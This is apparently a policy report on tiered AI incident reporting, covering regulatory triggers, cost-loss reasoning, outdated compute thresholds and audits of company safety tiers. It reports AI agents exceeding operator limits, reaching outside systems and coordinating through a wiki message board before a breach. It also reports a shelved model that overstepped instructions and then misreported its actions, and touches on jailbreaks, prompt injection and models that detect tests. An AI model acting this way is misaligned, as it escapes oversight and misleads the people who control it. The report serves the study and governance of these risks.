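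Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, and 70 in every 100,000 show signs of a crisis each week. The regulator sets the tolerance at 84 in 100,000, 20% above this baseline, and an alarm goes off if the rate exceeds it for four weeks in a row. If a new version of the model raises the rate to 90, about 140,000 more people than usual will show these signs each week before the alarm goes off.

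The rule has two weaknesses. If the number of users grows by half and the rate stays at 70, the number of people affected rises from 490,000 to 735,000 without triggering an alarm. And if the company resets the baseline every year, the rate can rise by 15% a year and double in five years without ever exceeding the tolerance. A regulator can guard against both by keeping the original baseline and adding an upper limit on the total number of people affected. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to state in advance the point at which a disruption would become intolerable.

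Nobody could apply such a rule across the industry today, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things and have published one-off studies rather than continuous figures. Gomez and colleagues would therefore start with common definitions of harm, then set up continuous monitoring, and then choose tolerances. If regulators skip the first two steps, each developer will in effect set its own baseline.

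Starting from today's rate is also risky because it treats the existing level of harm as normal. A tolerance can show that a standing condition is getting worse, but somebody still has to decide whether the original 490,000 was acceptable.

### The new federal channels

In October 2026, the US government began building reporting channels that cover much smaller events than the state laws do. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for them to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

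The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA, which deal with technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity respectively, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance's ten practices range from monitoring agents to notifying the government. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test AI, but notes that it is voluntary.

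Its main contribution is to define a "control incident", which happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both appear to be control incidents, so the guidance would cover events that California's law does not.

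The definition excludes actions that an adversary directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Engineers need this distinction because an agent that was tricked needs a different fix from one that misbehaved on its own. But establishing whether an adversary was involved can take weeks, which could delay reports. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria for this reason, and point out that countries have to report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. It is better to report first and determine the cause later. The Super Intelligence Force's process could allow this, since it also covers hacks and jailbreaks.

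Jailbreaks need a severity rating of their own, because a known jailbreak is a hazard even if nobody has used it to do harm. The rating should depend on what the jailbreak unlocks, how reliably it works and how much skill it takes to use. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear is trivial, but one that reliably gives beginners expert help with a biological weapon should be reported to the authorities at once.

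California could make the federal approach partly binding. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services approve federal rules or guidance that are at least as strict as the state's reporting requirements. A developer that chooses to follow those instead breaks state law if it does not meet them. But few developers would choose a stricter standard unless it spared them from reporting separately to several governments.

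The federal definitions may also change soon. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency plans to update its guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and to look at how companies share information about AI incidents.

### Where to put the first reporting tier

These proposals can be combined into a scale that starts well below serious harm:

| Tier | What triggers a report |
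|---|---|
| Hazard | A severe jailbreak or other listed flaw, or an abnormal rise in a standing condition |
| Near miss | An agent goes beyond its operator's limits and reaches a live system that belongs to someone else, even if it does no damage |
| Incident | Measurable harm above a modest threshold, counting small events with one cause together |
| Serious incident | One of the outcomes in the AI Act, or an event on a short always-report list, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights |

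The near-miss tier would have covered every event in the earlier table except the flaw in OpenAI's sandbox, which nobody knew about. It might also have given some warning of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents were using the German wiki as a message board in May, about two months before other agents used a message board to organise the attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, though it is unclear how much it understood at the time. If the company had been required to report what it knew, a regulator could have asked how the agents were reaching the open internet.

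GovAI also recommends that governments require reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Companies may not be candid, because a good report explains what failed and what the engineers knew, which, as Hoefer notes, is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to read. GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. Aviation investigators, who on principle do not assign blame, already look into near misses. Some protection is probably necessary, because the developer is often the only one that knows a near miss has happened.

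Others would keep the reporting threshold high. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to have AI companies report all their cyber incidents to the state. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies may come to treat even the existing reports as a formality. This is a fair objection to a tier that covers every hazard, since developers find minor flaws in their models all the time. It is weaker against a near-miss tier limited to agents that reach other people's systems. Reporting those events would take little work unless they are common, in which case governments need to know about them.

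## What each tier should require, and the risk of over-regulation

A low trigger is defensible only if the duty attached to it is light. Economists and weather forecasters match the two with the cost-loss rule. A response is worth triggering when the probability of harm, p, is higher than the cost of the response, C, divided by the loss it would avert, L:

p > C ÷ L

Suppose an AI-assisted attack would do 10,000 units of damage, where a unit might be $1 million. Telling the regulator about a risky model costs 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds 0.01%. Delaying the model's release costs 100 units, so it is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 1%. If the chance is 0.1%, the company should have to notify the regulator but be free to release the model.

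Most alarms under this rule will be false. If a 1% chance triggers a delay, about 99 in 100 delays will prove unnecessary, and if a 0.01% chance triggers a notification, about 9,999 in 10,000 notifications will. A high rate of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that a trigger is too low, unless the response is burdensome.

### Adjusting the rule

The simple calculation assumes that the response prevents the whole loss, but a notification prevents nothing by itself. If a notification gives the regulator a 10% chance of stopping an attack that would otherwise succeed, it averts an average of 1,000 units of loss per attack, and the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.1%.

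Cheap measures also weaken the case for expensive ones. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and a halt to development would cost 2,000 units and certainly prevent it. Without other safeguards, the halt is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 20%. If safeguards already stop 80% of such attacks, the expected loss from an attack falls to 2,000 units, and the halt would break even only if an attack were certain. If the loss were instead 1 million units, 200,000 would remain, and a halt would be worthwhile above 1%. Halts make sense mainly when the possible loss is very large or the safeguards don't work.

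Nobody knows how large the losses from most AI disasters would be, but a government can ask for estimates. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks.

The probability is harder to estimate, and an error of a factor of ten is quite possible. If the best estimate is 0.3%, the true figure might be anywhere from 0.03% to 3%. Notification is worthwhile across that whole range, but the delay is worthwhile only near the top. This is a good reason to impose light duties in uncertain cases and require better evidence before imposing heavy ones.

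The rule also treats a sure loss of 1 unit as equal to a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 units. People who are especially averse to disasters, like the Dutch nuclear regulators, would act sooner. The rule applies only below the intolerable level, where costs and benefits still count.

### A ladder of duties

The table applies the simple rule to five duties. The costs are invented, and the loss is again 10,000 units.

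| Duty | What the company must do | Cost | Worthwhile above | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Keep test results, training logs and reports of unexpected behaviour | 0.1 | 0.001% | It continues for as long as the model is in use |
| Notification | Tell the regulator what it found and what it plans to do | 1 | 0.01% | The regulator closes the case |
| Extra testing | Let an outside team repeat the tests and try harder ones | 10 | 0.1% | Two rounds in a row give reassuring results |
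| Stronger safeguards | Delay release until outsiders confirm that new protections work | 100 | 1% | Outsiders confirm it |
| Halt | Stop training and withdraw the model | 2,000 | 20% | The regulator approves a new safety argument, or the order expires |

Record-keeping costs almost nothing if a company does it from the start, but missing logs are hard to reconstruct after an incident. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy that developers can adapt, includes record-keeping along with readiness for serious incidents. Notification gives the information to someone outside the company, who may know something the company does not, such as that a rival reported the same behaviour last week.

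Extra testing produces better evidence for the next decision. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, proposes a federal testing programme for this purpose, which would give Congress data for later oversight.

An invented example shows how much a second test can help. Suppose 2 models in 1,000 would cause an attack if released, and a test catches 95% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It will flag about 52 models, including about 2 dangerous ones, so a flagged model has roughly a 4% chance of being dangerous. That justifies a delay but is far too low to justify a halt. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also flags the model, the chance rises to about 42%, and a halt is worthwhile. If both tests use the same weak prompts, however, they are not independent, and the second adds very little.

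Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to regulate safeguards. In the first, the regulator sets the permitted level of risk and the company chooses the cheapest measures that achieve it. In their invented example, a technique costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model. The company would compare it with other techniques, and outsiders would check the result. In the second approach, the regulator requires particular safeguards at each tier, whatever they cost.

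The first approach rewards companies for inventing cheaper protections, but it works only if someone can measure how much each one reduces the risk, which is currently doubtful for most safeguards. Caputo and colleagues suggest that security against theft may be worth requiring regardless of cost. A sensible compromise would set fixed security requirements and give companies more freedom over filters and access rules, which they can change within days.

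METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 company policies, finds that both kinds of measure are already common. A government could therefore build on what companies do at this tier instead of designing every requirement itself.

A halt needs legal authority as well as a trigger. Representative Ted Lieu has introduced a bill to give the US government a clear process for shutting down dangerous models, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, an article on his office's website. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A high trigger suits such a drastic response, but lower tiers still need lighter duties,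 or the scale will have only one threshold that triggers any action.

### Moving back down

A scale that adds duties but never removes them will eventually over-regulate, even if each duty was justified when it was triggered. Regulators therefore also need rules for removing duties.

A model can reasonably move down a tier if the first test was wrong, new safeguards have reduced the risk, or society has become better defended. For example, if every hospital has patched the software that a model could attack, the same skill is less dangerous. A lower test score is not usually the reason, because models rarely become less capable after release.

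Each reason needs its own evidence. A company that says the test was wrong should have to explain the error and pass a better test. A company that relies on its safeguards should show that skilled attackers failed to get around them. Caputo and colleagues would let safeguards count towards placing a model in a lower tier, but they note that attackers can currently remove or circumvent them. An extremely capable model may therefore belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer adds.

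Moving a model down a tier should also take stronger evidence than keeping it there. Suppose a score of 60 triggers extra testing and scores vary by 5 points between runs. If a score of 59 ended the duty, the model could enter and leave the tier repeatedly. Requiring two scores below 50 would avoid this. Caputo and colleagues similarly want larger safety margins in higher tiers, and a heavier burden of proof on anyone who wants to reduce those margins.

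The regulator needs deadlines as well. A company that has fixed a problem should not lose months of sales because nobody has read its report. Light duties can continue by default until someone lifts them. An order to delay or halt should lapse unless the regulator renews it and gives its evidence, perhaps every 30 days. This puts more of the work on the regulator when the cost to the company is high.

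### The case against early triggers

The tiered system works in theory because the lowest tiers require little and the regulator removes requirements that are no longer needed. Critics doubt that, in practice, the lower tiers would stay light or that regulators would remove unneeded requirements.

They can point to nuclear power, the industry whose colour bands are among the best models for early warning. *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, which discusses a bill drafted by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, includes the argument that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped nearly all new nuclear construction for decades, and that US drug regulation does much the same to new drugs. The person making this argument favours strict limits on AI and sees the slowdown as the point of the bill. Cheap gas and high building costs also held nuclear power back. Still, a regulator's safety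 record can look excellent partly because it has kept the industry from growing.

False alarms do the most damage when the response is disruptive. In the example with two tests, the first flagged about 50 safe models. The false alarms would do 50 units of damage if each flag led to a notification, but 100,000 if each led to a halt, five times the 20,000 units that the two dangerous models could do. A legislature may well choose the halt after a frightening incident.

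Many compliance costs are fixed, so they weigh most on small developers. A compliance team and an annual audit that together cost $2 million would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. The large company may welcome the rule if it keeps smaller rivals out.

Privacy law provides some evidence of the risk of over-regulation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the EU's data protection rules led about a third of the apps in Google's store to exit, and that launches of new apps then fell by half. Some of those exits may have been desirable. The rules also applied to developers of every size from the first day, so the finding is stronger evidence against imposing heavy duties on everyone than against light duties that increase with the danger.

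Different rules in different places multiply the fixed costs. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal framework built on six principles, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a mixed response from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws, and calls a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". On the ladder, if five state regulators each required a different form, a notification costing 1 unit could cost 5, and the right trigger would be five times higher.

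Lost benefits are easy to overlook because the people who would have gained seldom know it. If 100 million people would each get $10 a month of value from a new model, a one-month delay costs them $1 billion. The figure would be higher for a model that speeds up the search for drugs. Caputo and colleagues agree that regulators should count such losses, but they find benefits even harder to measure than risks and would concentrate on harm until the methods improve. Critics can fairly reply that leaving out benefits because they are hard to estimate treats them as zero.

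### How thresholds go out of date

AI changes so quickly that a well-placed trigger can be wrong within a year or two. The clearest example is the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed it by the end of 2028, with more crossing each year than the year before. The paper forecasts that 45 to 148 models will have crossed 10²⁶, the threshold California and New York use, by the same date.

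Reaching the threshold is also no longer very expensive. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what a well-run Nvidia H100 achieves, would need about 7 million hours to complete 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that is $14 million. A medium-sized company can afford this, and would then have duties the EU designed for the world's most advanced models.

The cost of using a model of a given quality is falling even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The rate varies between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold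 a year for one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold for a harder one.

The best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers a growing number of large models that are far behind the frontier, and misses small models that can do what the largest ones could when legislators set it.

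Capability thresholds avoid the second error, because a small model that shows a dangerous capability in testing still triggers them, but they don't avoid the first. Once anyone can download a model with a given skill, another developer who reaches that level adds little risk but has the same duties as the first developer to reach it. The skill may still be just as dangerous, but by then better defences would probably reduce the risk more than rules for developers would.

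### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

False alarms also do harm if they teach people to ignore real ones. US tornado warnings are a good case for checking whether this happens, since about three-quarters of them have been false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the US with different false-alarm rates. Where a larger share of warnings had been false, tornadoes killed and injured more people, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

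They also found that the effect of false alarms was about as large as the effect of lead time. Forecasters therefore couldn't save lives simply by warning more readily, because people would trust the warnings less, which would cancel the benefit of the extra ones. Warning less readily wouldn't save lives either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold anyway, with fewer false alarms but more missed storms and less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that forecasters' skill had not changed.

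Other researchers have not found people ignoring warnings in this way. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied residents of the southeastern US and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents didn't know the rate, and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

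The two results are hard to reconcile. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which matter most, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways their model missed. Lim and colleagues asked people directly about their behaviour, but people do not always do what they say. A designer should treat some fatigue as possible but not proved.

The cost-loss rule can account for fatigue. If repeated false alarms halve the chance that people respond properly, each warning averts half as much harm, so the trigger should be twice as high. Households can ignore a siren, but the people responding to an AI warning would mostly be company staff and regulators, whom the law can require to act. For example, a company can't lawfully ignore an order to test its model. Regulators can still become complacent, as bank supervisors did with their watch lists.

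Warnings also take up people's time, even if everyone heeds them. Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, at a cost of $2.7 billion a year, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. At the time, each warning covered a whole county. In 2007 the National Weather Service began to draw warnings around the storm's path, so fewer people had to interrupt what they were doing. Similarly, if an AI model is good at attacking industrial control systems, a regulator could restrict that kind of request and leave the model's other uses alone.

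### The colour-coded terror alert

The US government's terrorism alert system had a different problem. It began in March 2002 with five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. Officials never lowered the national level below yellow, the middle colour, so the two lowest levels went unused. They raised it to orange five times in the first two years. The level for air travel stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended in 2011.

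An alert that lasts for nearly five years gives travellers no reason to do anything different today. The colour also gave them no information about the threat or how to respond. Officials had little incentive to lower the alert level, because an attack soon afterwards would have ended careers and they faced almost no consequences for keeping an unnecessary orange alert in place.

The replacement uses alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a stated date. AI scales need the same features. Each tier should have a duty that someone can carry out, and an official who keeps a model in a high tier should have to justify the decision regularly. Most notifications can stay between the company and the regulator. The public needs to hear about a danger if people can do something about it, or if the regulator has failed to act.

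### Four remedies for outdated rules

A scheduled review is the simplest remedy, but annual reviews are too slow for capability triggers. If capabilities double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with 1.8-fold in three months. Legislatures can't revise a law every quarter, so they would have to set the scale's purpose and limits and let an agency adjust the thresholds. The EU's AI Act does some of this by letting the European Commission change the compute threshold as the technology develops. A developer can also argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold.

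Some events, such as a serious incident or a new technique that makes old models more capable, should prompt a review before the next scheduled one. METR's sample framework sets out triggers for reassessing a company's policy. Reviews can also weaken a scale that works, as may have happened when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped its rule for combining small faults. A regulator should publish its reasons for each change and apply the old and new triggers to past cases to show what would have been different.

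Expiry dates are stronger because a rule ends unless someone renews it, but they don't guarantee that anyone looks at the evidence. The USA Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had 16 provisions with expiry dates. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020 during a political dispute. If an early-warning scale lapsed in a similar dispute, a country could be left without any warning system just as models became more dangerous. Expiry dates suit individual orders, such as a halt, and perhaps the more burdensome duties. Record-keeping and notification should continue by default.

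A threshold can also rise with the largest training run so far, instead of staying at a fixed number of operations. For example, it can cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's computing power. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a threshold would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator can plan for that workload, and small developers who are well behind would be exempt.

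The fourth remedy is to place duties on companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a trigger based on a company's characteristics, such as its spending on AI research. A large developer's safety depends on its security, its staff and how it uses models internally, none of which is a property of a single model. California's law already imposes several duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

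Company thresholds protect start-ups well, but they too go out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A threshold of $1 billion a year in such spending would have excluded Anthropic in 2023, and many more companies may cross it by 2030. A company threshold would also exempt a small laboratory that trained a specialised model to design viruses. Company thresholds work best for general duties such as security and record-keeping, while a capability trigger should apply to any model that reaches it, whoever made it.

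Small developers still have to pay to find out whether they have reached it. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, another sample policy, has them run cheap tests while their models are substantially behind the frontier, and thorough ones only if the models catch up. Its example cut-off is the frontier of early 2024. If models on consumer hardware lag the frontier by a year, they would have passed that level by about early 2025, so even this light rule needs regular updating.

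### When rising thresholds hide rising risk

A threshold that moves with the field has a serious drawback, because it measures a model against other models, while the danger depends on what the model can do. Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is a tenth of that, and the largest run grows fourfold a year. After two years the threshold has risen from 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶. The model that was once the largest and most closely supervised is now exempt, although it can still do everything it could before.

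People can get used to danger, as engineers did before the Challenger disaster. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals in its booster rockets, a little more damage seemed acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called this "the normalization of deviance". An AI regulator that raised a trigger every time models crossed it without a disaster would make the same mistake.

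Benefits can also raise the trigger. If models become so useful that delaying one forfeits 1,000 units of benefit instead of 100, the cost-loss rule moves the trigger for a delay from 1% to 10%. That may be right for one model, but if 300 models each carried a 9% risk of a 10,000-unit loss, the rule would delay none of them and the expected loss would be 270,000 units. Caputo and colleagues warn that society is accepting the combined risk from all the companies, and a rule applied to one model at a time can't limit that total.

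Critics of fixed thresholds are right about compute, which is only a filter for deciding which models to examine. Regulators can raise the compute threshold freely as long as they keep examining the models most likely to be dangerous. They should raise a capability trigger only with evidence that the harm has become less likely or less severe, for example because tests exaggerated the skill or defences improved. It is not enough that many models have reached the trigger. If a skill is so widespread that regulating developers no longer reduces the risk, regulators can drop the duties that have become pointless and still record the risk at its true level. The intolerable level should stay fixed unless the public, through its government, decides to accept more harm.

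### A common hazard scale for the United States

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal for a shared national scale, appeared in the US in November 2026. In the same month, Senator Mark Kelly called for "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). The proposal uses similar language, but that is not enough to attribute it to Kelly. It is separate from Cantwell's October framework.

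Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST and the Department of Energy's national laboratories would work with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan to implement them.

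Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities, and would check safeguards during development. The proposal compares this to the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories. Companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face penalties for concealing them.

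A common scale would fix one of the main faults of the current system, that "Critical" at one company has no clear equivalent at another. It could also help small developers, who would not have to invent their own. Examiners working inside companies could help the regulator hear about worrying results sooner, though after years there they may come to share the company's views.

Nuclear and biological safety scales have different strengths as templates for AI tiers. The US Department of Energy grades a nuclear facility by how much harm an uncontrolled release could do, without counting most of the safeguards. An AI scale that did the same would grade a model as if it had no safeguards, as Raman and colleagues want for some thresholds. Laboratory biosafety levels are better at matching precautions to the work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, US laboratories could run routine tests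 on patient samples at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. An AI regulator could similarly ask for more protection when a company gives a model access to a biology laboratory than when the same model answers homework questions.

The proposal leaves out most of what would protect against over-regulation. It does not specify how many levels there should be, how a model could move down, when the agencies would revise the scale, or what would happen to a small developer whose model reached a high level. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, capabilities would roughly triple during the six months the agencies are given to write the levels. The agencies would therefore have to define levels above what any current model can do, and start revising the scale almost as soon as they published it.

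## Checking that the tiers fire in time

An agency that keeps revising a scale can best test the current version by replaying past cases. An auditor takes the scale as it stood on a given date, applies it to the models or incidents of the time using only the evidence available then, and compares the alarms with what happened next.

### What an auditor counts

For each trigger, the auditor needs four results:

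- **Lead time:** how long after the trigger fired a case reached the level that the trigger protects
- **Missed cases:** how many cases reached that level with no warning at all
- **False alarms:** how many cases set off the trigger but would never have reached that level
- **Skipped tiers:** how many cases jumped past a tier between two tests, so that its duties never applied

To tell whether a tier fired in time, the auditor has to subtract the time the response takes from the lead time. In the invented example of a model that could attack power grids, the model reached level 3 in April and the intolerable level 5 in September, which is a lead time of five months. If a company began responding when the trigger fired in April and needed three months to limit access, it would have finished two months before the model reached level 5, but a company that needed nine months to build stronger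 security would have finished four months too late.

The bank capital tiers show why lead time should be measured separately from misses and false alarms. They missed few of the banks that failed and caused few obvious false alarms, but they often fired too late to save the bank.

There have been no AI catastrophes to test the tiers against, so the auditor has to measure how much warning each tier gives before a model reaches the next one. If a model reaches tier 2 in March and a successor reaches tier 3 in November, the tier 2 trigger gave eight months of warning. If no model has reached tier 3 yet, the auditor can record only a minimum, which is the time since a model first reached tier 2.

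False alarms are harder to count because the term covers two different mistakes. The model may never have had the ability it was flagged for, or it may have had the ability but nobody would have misused it. If the company has kept a copy of the model, an auditor can often find out whether it had the ability by running newer and better tests, but nobody can determine with any confidence whether someone would have misused it.

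Assessors who know how a case ended will tend to find the warning signs obvious, so the auditor should hide the outcome where possible and have two teams grade each case separately. The auditor should also include ordinary cases, which were missing from Gomez and colleagues' trial of ten notable incidents.

Even a careful audit of AI tiers will provide only weak evidence for some years, because there are so few cases. Suppose an auditor replays five crossings and finds that the scale missed none of them. A scale that misses 45% of crossings would still produce that result about one time in 20.

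### The record of tiers reached

The table lists the clearest declarations by the three companies whose frameworks define such tiers.

| Date | Declaration | Evidence | Were safeguards ready? | Time to the next tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic applies its third safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4 | Tests could not rule out serious help with weapons | Yes, at launch, though Anthropic later found a gap in a filter | At least 17 months |
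| By June 2025 | Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro has reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks | Results on hacking tests | Partly; Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards | At least 5 months |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | A precaution, without definitive evidence | Yes, at launch | No Critical rating in biology known |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | A precaution, without definitive evidence | Yes, at launch | About 6 months |

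Only the last row has a known end point, OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Critical cyber abilities in Astra. The six months between the High declaration and that announcement would have been enough to vet users and limit access, but not to complete a response that takes nine months. The real gap may have been shorter, since OpenAI declared High as a precaution and GPT-5.3-Codex may not quite have reached that level.

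OpenAI also did not use the six months to specify the safeguards for Critical, which was one of the easiest ways to prepare. A trigger that fires on time may achieve little if nobody has to prepare for the next tier.

Google's framework similarly lets the company choose specific safeguards when a model reaches a level, because Google thinks it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. That is a reasonable worry about details, but a company can at least work out in advance which safeguards take longest to build.

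Google's cyber alert came with a warning that later versions might reach the critical level within months. In November 2025, Google still placed Gemini 3 Pro below that level. This doesn't make the alert a false alarm, because an alert threshold is supposed to fire before the company is sure.

Anthropic's biology threshold seems to have given the most time. In November 2026, nearly 18 months after first applying its third safety level, the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its upper threshold for weapons. But calling the safeguards "ready at launch" was too generous. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its misuse classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic therefore raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the estimate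 remained low. An auditor should check whether safeguards kept working, as well as whether they existed on the first day.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

The clearest case of a pre-release test stopping a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It did so after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

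*OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done. The model was also supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). Together, these findings make the decision to shelve the model look right, since an agent that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions and fewer people watching when it does.

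OpenAI made this decision under commercial pressure. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. The case is good evidence that a company grading itself will not always find a reason to release, contrary to what some critics assume.

This case is weaker evidence that published tiers work. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings depend on a model's capabilities, while the reported faults were in this model's behavior. An outsider can't tell from the phrase "the bar" how bad the results had to be, or whether earlier models would have passed. Stopping a release also does nothing about the risks of training the model or using it inside the company. For an auditor, the case counts as a success for pre-release testing, but nobody outside OpenAI could replay it.

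### Tests that run out

In three of the four declarations in the table, the company acted when its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, without establishing that it had.

Many safety tests are designed to rule out a danger. If a model fails most of 50 tasks that any capable attacker could do, it is probably not dangerous. But once a model passes 48 of them, the test is saturated. The model may be just short of the threshold or far beyond it, and the next model can pass at most two more tasks.

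Treating the tier as reached is the right response, because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the company. But the trigger then fires at the highest level the test can measure, which may not be the level the designer wanted. The company also can no longer measure how far away the next tier is. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have also saturated, according to ai.rud.is, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to such research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

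When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, instead of relying only on assessing whether models had crossed a threshold. The writers of a report can weigh evidence that no single test captures, but a report doesn't produce a score that triggers an obligation.

Harder tests help only if someone decides in advance what result would matter. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on biological research problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold but asks what higher number would have.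 He also doubts that this method will reveal a sudden jump in advance. His question matters because, without a number set beforehand, 20 or 30 days could also look like a modest improvement on the last model.

A numeric threshold can go out of date quickly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a cyber tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. On METR's own tasks, the best time horizon, also measured at a 50% success rate, rose from about five hours in late 2025 to about 12 by February 2026. If hacking skill kept pace, models went from below the tier to well above it within a few months. A company should therefore have a working test for the next tier before the current test saturates.

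### Models that suspect a test

An audit assumes that a model behaves in tests roughly as it does in use, and that assumption is getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

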